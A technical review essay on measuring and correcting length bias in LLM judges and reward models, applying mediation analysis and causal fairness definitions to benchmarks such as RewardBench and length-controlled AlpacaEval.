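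Crome improved accuracy on RewardBench, reaching 87.8% for one type of reward model built on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety and reasoning questions. On difficult chat comparisons, Crome fell one to three points behind RRM in three of six configurations. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of edit that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. These benchmarks test many features together, so they don't measure how much of the improvement comes from handling length better.

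Calling length spurious still allows it to affect the score an answer deserves. Srivastava and colleagues admit that changing a spurious feature can change a causal one, and that even a paraphrase may alter content by accident. In the worked example, length brings information, which they would presumably count as causal. Their graph then allows a longer answer to deserve a higher score because of its information. It rules out only an effect of length that remains when the causal attributes are held fixed, and measuring that effect requires separating it from the effect length has through those attributes.

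Padding burdens the reader, but it can lower the score an answer deserves only if the language model lists conciseness as an attribute for that question. Otherwise, the graph treats padding as harmless. The tie labels for pairs of irrelevant answers have a similar weakness, because a reader would probably prefer the shorter one. A reward model could also learn to ignore length only when an answer is off topic and still reward it elsewhere.

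### Expansion tests with truncation controls

A judge may pass a padding test because its scores don't respond to anything that extra length adds, including useful content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) checks for this by combining two tests. In the expansion test, a language model rewrites each of 50 answers to be longer without adding new facts, which raises the average length from 64 words to 178, so the longer answer is mostly filler. The truncation test pairs each of 25 thorough answers with a copy that stops after about 40% of the text, so the longer answer is more complete.

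The expansion score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. Truncation accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the complete answer. The table shows both for five LLM judges given a simple prompt.

| Judge | Expansion score | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
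| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges usually recognized the complete answer, but only the first three clearly tended to prefer filler. Soumik concludes that Claude and GPT-4o are more sensitive to quality, but the evidence is limited. With 50 pairs, the standard error of an expansion score can reach 0.14, so neither Claude's nor GPT-4o's score is distinguishable from zero. In 16 of the pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these by actual length, so about a third of the test did not involve added filler.

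The right target on each test also differs from the one it seems to be. Soumik labels a tie as the correct verdict on expansion pairs, but also says that a judge sensitive to quality might slightly favor the original. In the worked example, padding makes answers worse, so a judge whose verdicts followed the Bradley–Terry formula applied to true quality would get −0.24 on expansion. The same judge would get 82% on truncation. Claude's −0.12 might therefore be a correct response to filler rather than a bias against length.

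More elaborate prompts shifted these two judges toward longer answers. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised GPT-4o's expansion score from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Adding a rubric and asking for each verdict twice, once with the answers in each order, raised the scores to +0.28 and +0.14. The rubric includes completeness and depth of reasoning, which may lead a judge to mistake extra words for substance.

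The truncation test is most useful for detecting overcorrection. Judge 3 would choose the complete answer only half the time, even though its expansion score of zero looks ideal. The test can't detect that a judge overvalues length, since such a judge also picks the complete answer. Judge 1 would score 94%, higher than a judge with exactly the right weights, but its expansion score of +0.38 would reveal the bias. Neither test would reveal that Judge 2 overvalues information. It would score −0.24 on expansion and 92% on truncation, where high accuracy looks like a strength.

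## Separating direct effects from indirect ones

Padding and elaboration both make an answer longer, but only elaboration adds information. Mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference, uses such differences to divide a total effect into parts. In the worked example, length affects the score partly through the information the extra words carry, so information is a mediator, meaning a variable through which one thing affects another. The direct effect of length is any effect it has by other routes, and this part may seem to be the bias.

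Employment law contains a similar idea. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, discuss a 1996 American ruling on discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Robins and his colleagues treat qualifications as a mediator that the employer may consider, and say that discrimination has occurred if race also has a direct effect on the decision.

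### Controlled and natural effects

There are several ways to hold "everything else" the same. Let S(l, i) be the score a judge gives an answer of length l with information i, and let I(l) be the information the answer would carry at length l. Length is 0 for a short answer and 1 for a long one. Three effects are then

- controlled direct effect at i = average of S(1, i) − S(0, i)
- natural direct effect = average of S(1, I(0)) − S(0, I(0))
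- natural indirect effect = average of S(0, I(1)) − S(0, I(0))

The controlled direct effect is the change in score when short answers become long and every answer carries the same chosen amount of information, i. There is a separate one for each value of i. The natural direct effect is the change in score when each answer becomes long but keeps the information it had when short. The natural indirect effect is the change in score when each answer stays short but is given the information it would have had if long.

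In the worked example, short answers have no information on this scale (i = 0), so the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect at i = 0. Padding a short answer measures both. It changes the score by 0.8 for Judge 1, 0 for Judge 3 and −0.5 for Judges 2 and 4, and it changes quality by −0.5.

If any direct effect counted as bias, only Judge 3 would pass, and a perfect judge would appear biased against length. Treating burden as a second mediator would solve this, but would require deciding which mediators are legitimate. The direct effect also doesn't reveal that Judge 2 gives information too much weight. Length has the same direct effect on Judge 2's scores as on quality, but its indirect effect on those scores is 3 points instead of 2.

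### When the parts do not add up

The effects can disagree when length changes how much a judge rewards information. Suppose a judge's score depends on length and information as follows:

score = I + 0.8L − 0.3 × L × I, with I = 2L

This is Judge 1's treatment of length with an added interaction term, which matters only when an answer is both long and informative. Each unit of information earns 1 point in a short answer but only 0.7 in a long one, perhaps because the judge misses some details in long text. The table gives the scores of four possible answers.

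| | No information | Two units of information |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 2.0 |
| Long | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The total effect is 2.2, the difference between the short answer without information and the long answer with it. The natural direct effect is 0.8, the difference within the left column. The controlled direct effect at I = 2 is 0.2, the difference within the right column. The natural indirect effect is 2.0, the difference within the top row.

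The natural direct and indirect effects sum to 2.8, which is 0.6 more than the total effect. Each changes only one thing from the short answer without information, so neither includes the interaction, which is −0.3 × 1 × 2 = −0.6. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, describe a decomposition that lists the interaction separately. Here that gives a total effect of 0.8 + 2.0 − 0.6 = 2.2.

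Two other decompositions avoid a third term by assigning the interaction to one of the parts. One adds the natural direct effect to the difference within the bottom row, 0.8 + 1.4. The other adds the natural indirect effect to the difference within the right column, 2.0 + 0.2. Robins and colleagues give both, and both are mathematically correct. Steen and Vansteelandt, however, use "natural indirect effect" for the 1.4.

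Someone who calls the direct effect "the bias" could therefore report that bias makes up 36% of the total effect (0.8 out of 2.2) or 9% (0.2 out of 2.2). The choice also affects any correction, because no single deduction works for both padded and informative long answers. Subtracting 0.8 points from every long answer removes the reward for padding, but a long informative answer then scores 1.4, while a short answer with the same information scores 2. Subtracting 0.2 makes those two scores equal but leaves a reward of 0.6 for padding.

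The same ambiguity affects tests that edit answers. Kim and colleagues looked for length bias both by lengthening the shorter answer and by condensing the longer one. With this judge, lengthening an uninformative short answer would show a direct effect of 0.8, while condensing an informative long one would show 0.2. Both measurements would be correct, and they would differ because the answers contained different amounts of information.

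### Estimating the effects from existing answers

Researchers often have only a collection of finished answers and their scores. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, review the assumptions that allow someone to estimate causal effects from such data. Applied to a judge, the main ones for a controlled direct effect are these:

- Consistency: if an answer already has a given length and amount of information, its actual score is the score it would get if somebody set them to those values.
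- Positivity: every combination of length and information under comparison occurs among answers that are otherwise alike.
- No unmeasured confounding: no unmeasured variable affects both length and score, or both information and score.

The worked example violates positivity. Since I = 2L, every long answer has two units of information and every short one has none, so the collection contains only two of the four answers in the table above, those scoring 0 and 2.2. A researcher could attribute 2.2 points to length and none to information, or 1.1 points to each unit of information and none to length. Collecting more answers of the same two kinds wouldn't show which explanation is right.

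Natural effects also require that no unmeasured variable affects both length and information, and that nothing length influences affects both information and score by separate routes. A variable that violates the second condition is called a recanting witness, an idea Ogburn and VanderWeele trace to a 2005 paper by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl.

Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate the problem with a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent another 552 a booklet. Researchers might ask how much of the workshops' effect on mental health came from helping people find work. But the workshops may also have raised people's confidence, which could both help them find work and improve their mental health directly. To isolate the effect through employment, researchers would have to assume that the same person's confidence rose when considering one of these effects and stayed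 unchanged when considering the other.

Section headings could play this role in judging. Suppose long answers are more likely to have headings. Headings lead the writer to cover more topics, which adds information, and the judge also gives answers with headings a higher score because they look organised. To find the natural direct effect of length, we need the score of an answer that has the headings it would have if it were long, but the information its writer would have supplied in a short version, which might have had no headings.

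Existing answers don't contain enough evidence to calculate the natural direct effect of length. Suppose 60% of long answers and 20% of short ones have headings. Perhaps every answer that would have headings when short would also have them when long, or perhaps none would. Each answer exists in only one version, so both possibilities fit the data. They can imply different natural direct effects if the judge's reward for headings depends on how much information the answer contains.

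### Rerunning the judge on edited text

In medicine and social science, part of this difficulty is permanent. The quantity S(1, I(0)) combines what happens at one length with what would have happened at another. Robins and colleagues call such quantities cross-world counterfactuals and note that one person can't receive two levels of the same treatment at once. Steen and Vansteelandt conclude that no study design can guarantee the assumptions needed to estimate these quantities.

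A judge is easier to study because it can score several versions of one answer in separate sessions. A researcher can keep a short answer, write a longer version with the same information, and submit both. The longer version's score is S(1, I(0)), so the researcher can measure that quantity directly.

This makes several of the assumptions testable, or unnecessary:

- To check consistency, a researcher can score the same text repeatedly and try several kinds of padding. If one kind raises the score and another lowers it, then "long, with no added information" doesn't describe a single treatment.
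- Positivity holds by construction if the researcher writes the missing combinations.
- The writer's ability no longer confounds the comparison.
- The researcher can vary headings separately from information to see whether they affect the score by their own route.

When a judge compares two answers side by side, the length of one affects the verdict on the other. This is an example of interference, which Ogburn and VanderWeele mainly write about and which occurs when one subject's treatment affects another's outcome. Researchers can measure it by keeping one answer fixed and changing the other.

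Checking whether the padded version contains the same information takes human readers or a careful check of each claim. Rerunning the judge can't show this. It also can't reveal I(1), the information a writer would have supplied in a longer answer, because that depends on the writer.

Robins and colleagues propose defining mediation without cross-world quantities by dividing the treatment into components that an experimenter could, in principle, apply separately. For length, the components might be extra words and extra facts. The four answers in the table above are then the four groups of an ordinary experiment.

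One of the four answers, the short one with all the facts of the elaborated one, may be impossible to write because the facts may not fit. Without it, researchers can't measure the natural indirect effect of 2.0 or the controlled direct effect of 0.2. They can still measure the decomposition 0.8 + 1.4, which needs only a short answer, a padded version and an elaborated version. This is a practical reason to prefer that decomposition, but it doesn't make the direct effect of 0.8 a better definition of bias.

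### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known use of mediation in this field dates from 2024 and relied on existing answers. Dubois and colleagues had AlpacaEval verdicts on more than 120 models. They asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fitted a logistic regression for each model:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

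The model term represents the model's general advantage over the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The tanh function levels off as the difference in length grows, so each further increase in length counts for less. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

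The adjustment narrowed the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers. The win rate for concise answers rose from 22.9% to 41.9%, while the rate for detailed answers fell from 64.3% to 51.6%. The effect was smaller for some other models. Claude 2.1's range narrowed only from 15 points (9.2% to 24.4%) to 12 (18.2% to 30.3%).

Dubois and colleagues also compared the leaderboard with Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge had overvalued length relative to the voters, although the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). The voters may overvalue length too, and Dubois and colleagues call the Arena only a "silver standard".

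Unlike in the worked example, the treatment here is the model that wrote the answer, and length is the mediator. Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator and aim to estimate the model's controlled direct effect, with the length difference fixed at zero. Any gain from writing more, even from adding useful information, is then part of the indirect effect, and the adjustment removes it.

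Suppose, as a variation on the worked example, that the baseline always writes short answers, while the tested model elaborates on half the instructions and otherwise writes equally good short answers. Elaboration raises quality by 1.5 points, so a judge with exactly the right weights prefers the elaborated answers 82% of the time and the short ones 50% of the time, giving the model a win rate of 66%. The regression attributes the whole advantage to length, so the adjusted win rate is 50%. The model therefore gets no credit for elaborating where it improves the answer, even though the judge is unbiased.

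Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their choice to compare answers as if they had equal lengths is a limitation. This comparison suits a developer who wants to know which model writes better at a given length. But users receive answers at whatever length the model produces, so for them length is part of the model's performance.

The method also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both length and the verdict. To show how someone could exploit this, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Bad answers were then always short, so the regression attributed their losses to length. The true win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted one was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2% and barely changed the results for models that had not been manipulated this way. The same error can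 arise without cheating if a model writes more on subjects it handles well.

### Models that never match the baseline's length

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) object that the method doesn't check positivity. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there are no data on how good its answers would be at the baseline's length. The regression still produces an estimate, but only by extrapolating.

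If all of a model's answers are at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh in the formula lies between 0.96 and 1 for every instruction. The length term is then nearly constant, and the regression can hardly distinguish it from the model term. The penalty on φ, which protects against truncation, pushes the regression to attribute their shared effect to the model term. An adjusted win rate could therefore keep much of an undeserved reward for length.

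D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected such an error in one of their own results. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, in 20 ways. Training it to imitate a stronger model's answers made its own answers 1,883 characters longer on average and raised its length-controlled win rate by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain of the 20. But this method's best gain was only 2.5 points on one version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. Another method gained 7.7 points on that benchmark but only 5.1 on the length-controlled measure.

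This pattern is consistent with a failure of positivity but doesn't establish one, because the two benchmarks test different abilities, and imitating a stronger model might help more with open-ended instructions than with factual questions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues present the explanation as a possibility. When a model's ordinary answers don't cover the necessary range of lengths, they suggest prompting it for shorter or longer ones, which would replace extrapolation with data.

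Evaluators still adjust for length. Artificial Analysis does so for HealthBench, and Chatbot Arena introduced a similar regression that also covers formatting. A regression with more features needs more variation in the answers, so it doesn't avoid the positivity problem. Another approach is to create a baseline answer at the required length.

### Information as what length carries

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, took that approach because they disagreed that length itself was the problem. They argue that judges prefer longer answers mainly because these contain more information. They divide an answer's quality, as the judge perceives it, into two parts:

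quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and by definition doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured with conditional entropy. Entropy reflects how much variety a text contains, whether or not it is true or useful.

The first experiment varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. GPT-4 wrote answers that were deliberately biased, inconsistent, illogical, abusive or full of unrelated detail, then judged them against its ordinary answers. Each type won less than half the time. So did ordinary answers pasted three times in a row, which added length but no new information. In the second experiment, GPT-4 wrote concise and detailed answers. The detailed ones had more information mass than the ordinary ones and won more often, while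 the concise ones had less and won less often.

These results show that a judge can respond to both parts, but they don't establish the decomposition. Hu and colleagues state it as "Assumption 1", and neither experiment tests whether the parts add together. The second experiment changed length and information at the same time, so it measured a total effect. To show that length acts only through information, they would have to change length alone and find no effect.

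The pasted answers come closest to such a test, and their win rate fell. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of consistency, which counts as desirability. In another result, when GPT-4 wrote answers of increasing length, the win rate rose from 21% at about 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913 words, although information mass kept rising. They suggest that excessive length reduces desirability. But desirability is defined as independent of length, so length shouldn't be able to reduce it. The burden on the reader in the worked example would explain both results more simply.

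Their comparison with human readers is more informative. Twenty-five people who work in technology compared GPT-4's answers with the baseline's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each kind of answer won, according to the people, the LLM judge and the length-controlled adjustment. The last two columns show the results when the baseline answer had a similar length.

| Answers | People | Judge | Length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
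|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The unadjusted judge was within about five points of the human readers, while the length-controlled figure was 24 points too high for concise answers and 17 too low for the last group. Hu and colleagues conclude that the adjustment is unreliable. But the human readers saw answers of unequal length, while the adjustment estimates the result at equal length. The human results at matched length are a fairer comparison, and the length-controlled figure differs from those by about 6, 2 and 10 points.

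Even this comparison isn't exact, because the two methods equalise length differently. The regression estimates how the model would do at the baseline's length, while Hu and colleagues match the baseline to the model's length. They had GPT-4 write baseline answers in five ranges, from under 200 words to 800 to 1,000 words, and compared each tested answer with one from the same range. In mediation terms, the methods estimate controlled direct effects at different lengths, and these effects can differ when there is an interaction.

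Matching solves the positivity problem, since a model that writes only long answers is compared with other long answers. It also makes the judge agree closely with people. But like the regression, it removes both the credit for information that a longer answer carries and the penalty for writing too much. Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a long, redundant answer, while people preferred the shorter baseline. With a baseline of similar length, GPT-4 and people agreed. Both answers now contained the redundancy that had put people off.

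The method is more useful for testing whether a training improvement comes only from longer answers. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of TÜLU 2, a language model, before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training increased the largest model's average answer from 184 to 267 words. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual baseline and by 7.0 points against baselines of matched length. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained at matched length, though the ratio of the two gains isn't an exact share of the effect because they were measured against different baselines.

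### Mediators inside the network

Some researchers look for mediators inside the judge instead of in the answer. A text affects a judge's verdict only through the layers of the judge's neural network, and researchers can change the values in one layer while the network runs. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) uses this method on 41 LLM judges to trace how position and length influence their verdicts.

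They report that 82% of the biased effect was indirect, meaning that components influenced the verdict by changing later components instead of contributing directly to the output. Components that process each word position separately carried more of this indirect effect than attention components, which move information between positions.

The 82% figure measures how much of the judges' preference for length is indirect within the network, which doesn't establish how much of it is justified. For example, a judge might reward the exercise answer both for mentioning 30 minutes of activity a day and for using the phrase "muscular fortification". Both effects might pass through the same later layers and so count as indirect, but only the first depends on useful information.

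The distinction matters to anyone trying to repair a judge. A common method estimates each component's importance from its direct contribution to the output. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared its rankings with the effects of disabling components and found a correlation of only 0.31. A developer relying on this method would often change the wrong component.

They also found and removed a direction in each judge's internal values that represented length. Their measure of length bias moved from 0.41 to −0.11, so on average the judges went from favoring length to slightly disfavoring it, but their agreement with human labels didn't change. If an undeserved reward for length had been the main cause of the judges' errors, agreement should have improved. Perhaps the direction also carried deserved credit, so removing it corrected some verdicts and made others wrong.

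Further evidence comes from LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial questions pair a good answer with a worse one that looks better. The judges agreed with human labels only 46% of the time on these questions. Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a small classifier to predict the labels from the judges' internal values, and it was right 85% of the time. After they removed everything that length and eight other surface features could predict, it was still right 69% of the time, compared with 51% when they shuffled the labels.

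The judges' internal values therefore contained evidence of quality that surface features didn't account for. Mukherjee and Sitaram note that this doesn't show the judges used that evidence. The drop from 85% to 69% doesn't measure how much the classifier relied on superficial cues either, because removing everything that length predicts also removes any useful information that varies with length. Setting the length term to zero in AlpacaEval has the same effect.

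## Declaring some causal paths legitimate

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants for graduate study but only 34% of female applicants. Within each department, however, men and women had about the same chance of admission (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*). The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. On a causal graph, gender could affect admission directly or through the choice of department. Many commentators accept the effect through department choice and would object only to a direct effect.

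An evaluator could treat length the same way, by listing the routes through which it may properly affect a score and counting any effect through other routes as bias. Mediation analysis can divide an effect among routes, but it can't determine which routes are proper, because that depends on what makes an answer good.

### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues turn the Berkeley argument into a definition. A resolving variable, such as department choice, is one that the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if a directed path leads from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. They call this the skeptic viewpoint because it treats every path as suspect until someone justifies it.

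Their benevolent viewpoint allows every path except those that pass through a proxy. A proxy is a variable, such as a person's name, that the attribute influences and that should not affect the prediction. A predictor R shows no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to a different value leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

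Under the skeptic viewpoint, every effect of length on a judge's score is suspect unless it runs through information, while the benevolent viewpoint allows every effect unless it runs through padding. They disagree about effects that nobody has classified. Suppose long answers score higher because they tend to have headings, and nobody has decided whether headings should count. A skeptic would call this effect bias, and a benevolent evaluator would not.

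A skeptic therefore needs a complete list of legitimate causal paths. In the worked example, a perfect judge fails unless the list includes both information and burden. Even *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which tries to remove the influence of length, acknowledges that the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

The benevolent definition has a more serious problem, because a perfect judge fails it. Padding makes an answer worse, so a perfect judge deducts half a point for it, and changing the amount of padding changes the score. Judge 3 passes because it ignores padding. A judge that added half a point for padding and deducted half a point for burden would also pass, since the definition lets a proxy's influences cancel. Names on job applications don't raise this problem, because a name doesn't make anyone better or worse at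 the job. For length, the skeptic's definition works better, with both information and burden as resolving variables.

### Two causal graphs that fit the same data

Researchers can calculate an observational criterion, such as parity or equalized odds, from the joint distribution of the recorded variables, without intervening. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no observational criterion can determine in general whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even if it is the best possible predictor. In their proof, they assign causal graphs to the two lending scenarios from Hardt and colleagues.

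The argument also applies to answers. Let length be +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one, with half of the answers at each length. Each answer is good or bad, and the data also include its information and clarity. Let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula.

- In one graph, length influences information, and information alone determines the chance that the answer is good, which is σ(2 × information). Clarity equals information minus length. The best score is simply the amount of information.
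- In the other graph, length directly influences whether the answer is good, which is true of 88% of long answers and 12% of short ones. Good answers tend to be clearer, and information equals length plus clarity. The best score is length plus clarity.

Since length plus clarity equals information, the two scores are equal for every answer. Kilbertus and colleagues choose the random parts so that the variables have the same joint distribution in both graphs. For instance, 88% of the information values for long answers scatter around 2 and 12% scatter around 0, whichever graph is correct. But if information is the resolving variable, only the judge that adds length and clarity shows unresolved discrimination, because length affects its score through a path that bypasses information.

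Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. A common assumption called faithfulness would exclude the example, because it rules out statistical independence that arises only because influences balance exactly. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such exact relationships arise naturally when someone designs a predictor.

Ordinary confounding is often easier to deal with. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) invent an employer that hires 6.0% of applicants with a past conviction and 5.2% of those without one, which suggests no prejudice against people with convictions. But men have more convictions and are also more likely to be hired. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with a conviction and 12.5% of people without one. Anyone who recorded gender could calculate this, but the two graphs above have no such variable to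 record.

Someone who can run the judge can still tell the graphs apart. Suppose an editor lengthens a short answer without changing its information or clarity. The judge that scores information gives the same score, while the judge that adds length and clarity scores the longer answer two points higher.

### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

A stricter definition permits no paths at all. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with all the effects of that membership changed too. The simplest way to meet this definition is to use only variables that the attribute doesn't influence. In the worked example, these are correctness and other merit, the two variables Judge 3 uses.

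Counterfactual fairness can forbid decisions based even on the true outcome. If race influences who defaults on a loan, a lender who could foresee every default would still not be allowed to decide on that basis. Kusner and colleagues justify this by arguing that the influence may exist because society punishes people for something outside their control. This reason doesn't apply to length, since differences in answer length don't come from such injustice, and a reader who needs the extra information in a longer answer is better off with it.

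Path-specific fairness lies between these positions. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along paths that someone has disallowed. To remove it, they consider probability distributions that keep this effect within chosen limits and look for the one closest to the data. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the attribute differed only along the unfair paths. At Berkeley, the effect of gender through department choice violates counterfactual fairness, but path-specific fairness can allow it. If every path is unfair, path-specific fairness is the same as counterfactual fairness.

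Path-specific fairness also allows finer distinctions than resolving variables do. Suppose an evaluator wants to reward information a writer adds by covering the question more fully, but not information from tangents added to fill space. Both routes reach the score through information, so making information a resolving variable permits both, while a path-specific definition can permit the first and forbid the second. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that judging each path separately is more comprehensive, but consider it tedious in practice.

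A judge may need access to an answer's length to correct for it. Suppose Judge 1 has no separate measure of information, only a measure of thoroughness equal to I + 0.8L. If it also has access to length, it can subtract 0.8L and keep the information. Otherwise, it can remove the direct effect only by ignoring the thoroughness measure, which would turn it into Judge 3. Kilbertus and colleagues derive the same result for linear models in general.

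Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more likely to crash than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge that group. If the insurer includes race in its calculation, it can isolate the part of the preference for red that reflects aggressive driving.

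Chiappa and Gillam recommend correcting variables in this way instead of discarding them. They object that Nabi and Shpitser's method averages over everything the attribute influences along unfair paths, which loses information about the individual case. But even the corrected Judge 1 is inaccurate. Its formula, 2K + I + U, still omits the burden on the reader, so it scores long answers half a point too high. This error does not violate path-specific fairness, because burden lies on a permitted path.

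### The wrong weight on a permitted path

In the worked example, the effect along each path is the product of the weights on its arrows. For example, a long answer has two more units of information than a short one, and Judge 2 gives 1.5 points per unit, so length adds 3 points to the answer's score through information. The table shows the effects of making a short answer long.

| | Through information | Through burden | Directly | Total |
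|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Judge 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Judge 2 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge 4 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

When information and burden are resolving variables, only the direct effects count as bias. Judge 1 fails by 0.8 points, although it overvalues a long answer by 1.3. Judges 2 and 3 pass, although Judge 2 overvalues information by a full point and Judge 3 undervalues a long answer by 1.5 points. Judge 4 passes, as it should, because it treats length correctly. Here the criterion improves on the test of equal scores at equal quality, which made Judge 4 appear to favor length.

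Real judges may well resemble Judge 2. Zou and colleagues, who measured informativeness bias, also varied how often people preferred the less informative answer. People did so in 32% of comparisons in the original benchmark, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Information is a legitimate reason to prefer an answer, so a search for illegitimate paths would miss this fault. The judges might also be neglecting correctness, as Judge 4 does, which the definition would miss too.

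*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) translates two doctrines of discrimination law into causal terms. Disparate treatment means using the protected attribute itself in a decision, which corresponds to a direct effect. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice harms a group, which can happen through indirect effects or correlations. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity by showing that it is relevant to the job. The paper's procedure tests for a direct effect and for every other effect that the analyst has not excused as a business necessity. It doesn't test the excused effects, so Judges 2 and 3 would also pass.

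In a later paper, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, add a requirement for the excused paths. The attribute must affect the prediction along each of them by as much as it affects the true outcome. For a judge, the full rule is

- on a forbidden path: effect of length on score = 0
- on a permitted path: effect of length on score = effect of length on quality

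Parity and calibration conflict in general, but Plečko and Bareinboim regard them as the ends of a range. Forbidding every causal path leads to parity, permitting every path leads to calibration, and permitting only some leads to a position in between that depends on which paths are permitted.

Under this rule, each judge's row in the table has to match the row for quality. Judge 1 fails on the direct path and on burden, Judge 2 on information, and Judge 3 on both information and burden. Judge 4 matches everywhere. The rule is stricter than comparing totals. A judge with the formula 2K + 0.75I + U would add 1.5 points when a short answer became long, as quality does, but it would undervalue information by half a point and would not penalize padding.

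An evaluator can also apply the rule to the correlation between length and correctness, which arises from the writer's ability rather than from length. Ability accounts for 0.6 points of the average difference in quality between long and short answers. It accounts for the same amount of the difference in scores from Judges 1, 2 and 3, but only 0.3 points for Judge 4. Requiring the contribution of ability to scores to match its contribution to quality would reveal Judge 4's fault without attributing it to how the judge treats length.

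COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, shows how much the extra requirement can matter. Plečko and Bareinboim estimate that race, through criminal record and the degree of the charge, affected actual reoffending by 5.1 percentage points and the tool's predictions by 7.7 points. The two 95% confidence intervals barely overlap. In their scenario, a court forbids this route, so any effect along it is a violation. If the court had permitted it, the older procedure would have excluded the effect, while the newer one would have shown that the predictions probably gave it too much weight, as Judge 2 does with information.

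Business necessity is also relevant to whether a judge should use length as evidence of correctness. According to *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), the legal argument often depends on whether a less discriminatory practice would achieve the same utility. In the worked example, length was worth 0.6 points as evidence when the judge couldn't check correctness, and 0.10 when it had a check that was 95% accurate. A developer who could run the check would have little reason to claim that using length is necessary.

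### From scores to verdicts

A judge can give length the right weight in its scores and still exaggerate its effect when converting those scores into verdicts. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) imagine a company that has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model predicts these probabilities correctly, and the company then hires everyone whose probability is at least 50%. It hires all the men and none of the women, so a gap of two percentage points becomes a gap of 100. Plečko and Bareinboim say that a path has strong business necessity if it is allowed to carry this amplification, and weak business necessity if it is allowed to carry only the original difference.

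Judges amplify differences in the same way. Suppose a judge with exactly the right weights compares a short correct answer with a long correct one that is better by 1.5 points. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the long answer an 82% chance of winning, but a judge that always picks the higher score chooses it every time. A user who will read only one answer should want this, so strong necessity seems appropriate in that case. On a leaderboard, always picking the higher score would turn a moderate advantage into a 100% win rate. AlpacaEval reduces the problem by averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting wins.

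### Quality as a resolving variable

A simpler option might be to make quality the only resolving variable, so that length could affect the score only by making the answer better. Kilbertus and colleagues mention a version of this idea, in which the true outcome is the only resolving variable and their definition becomes a causal counterpart of equalized odds.

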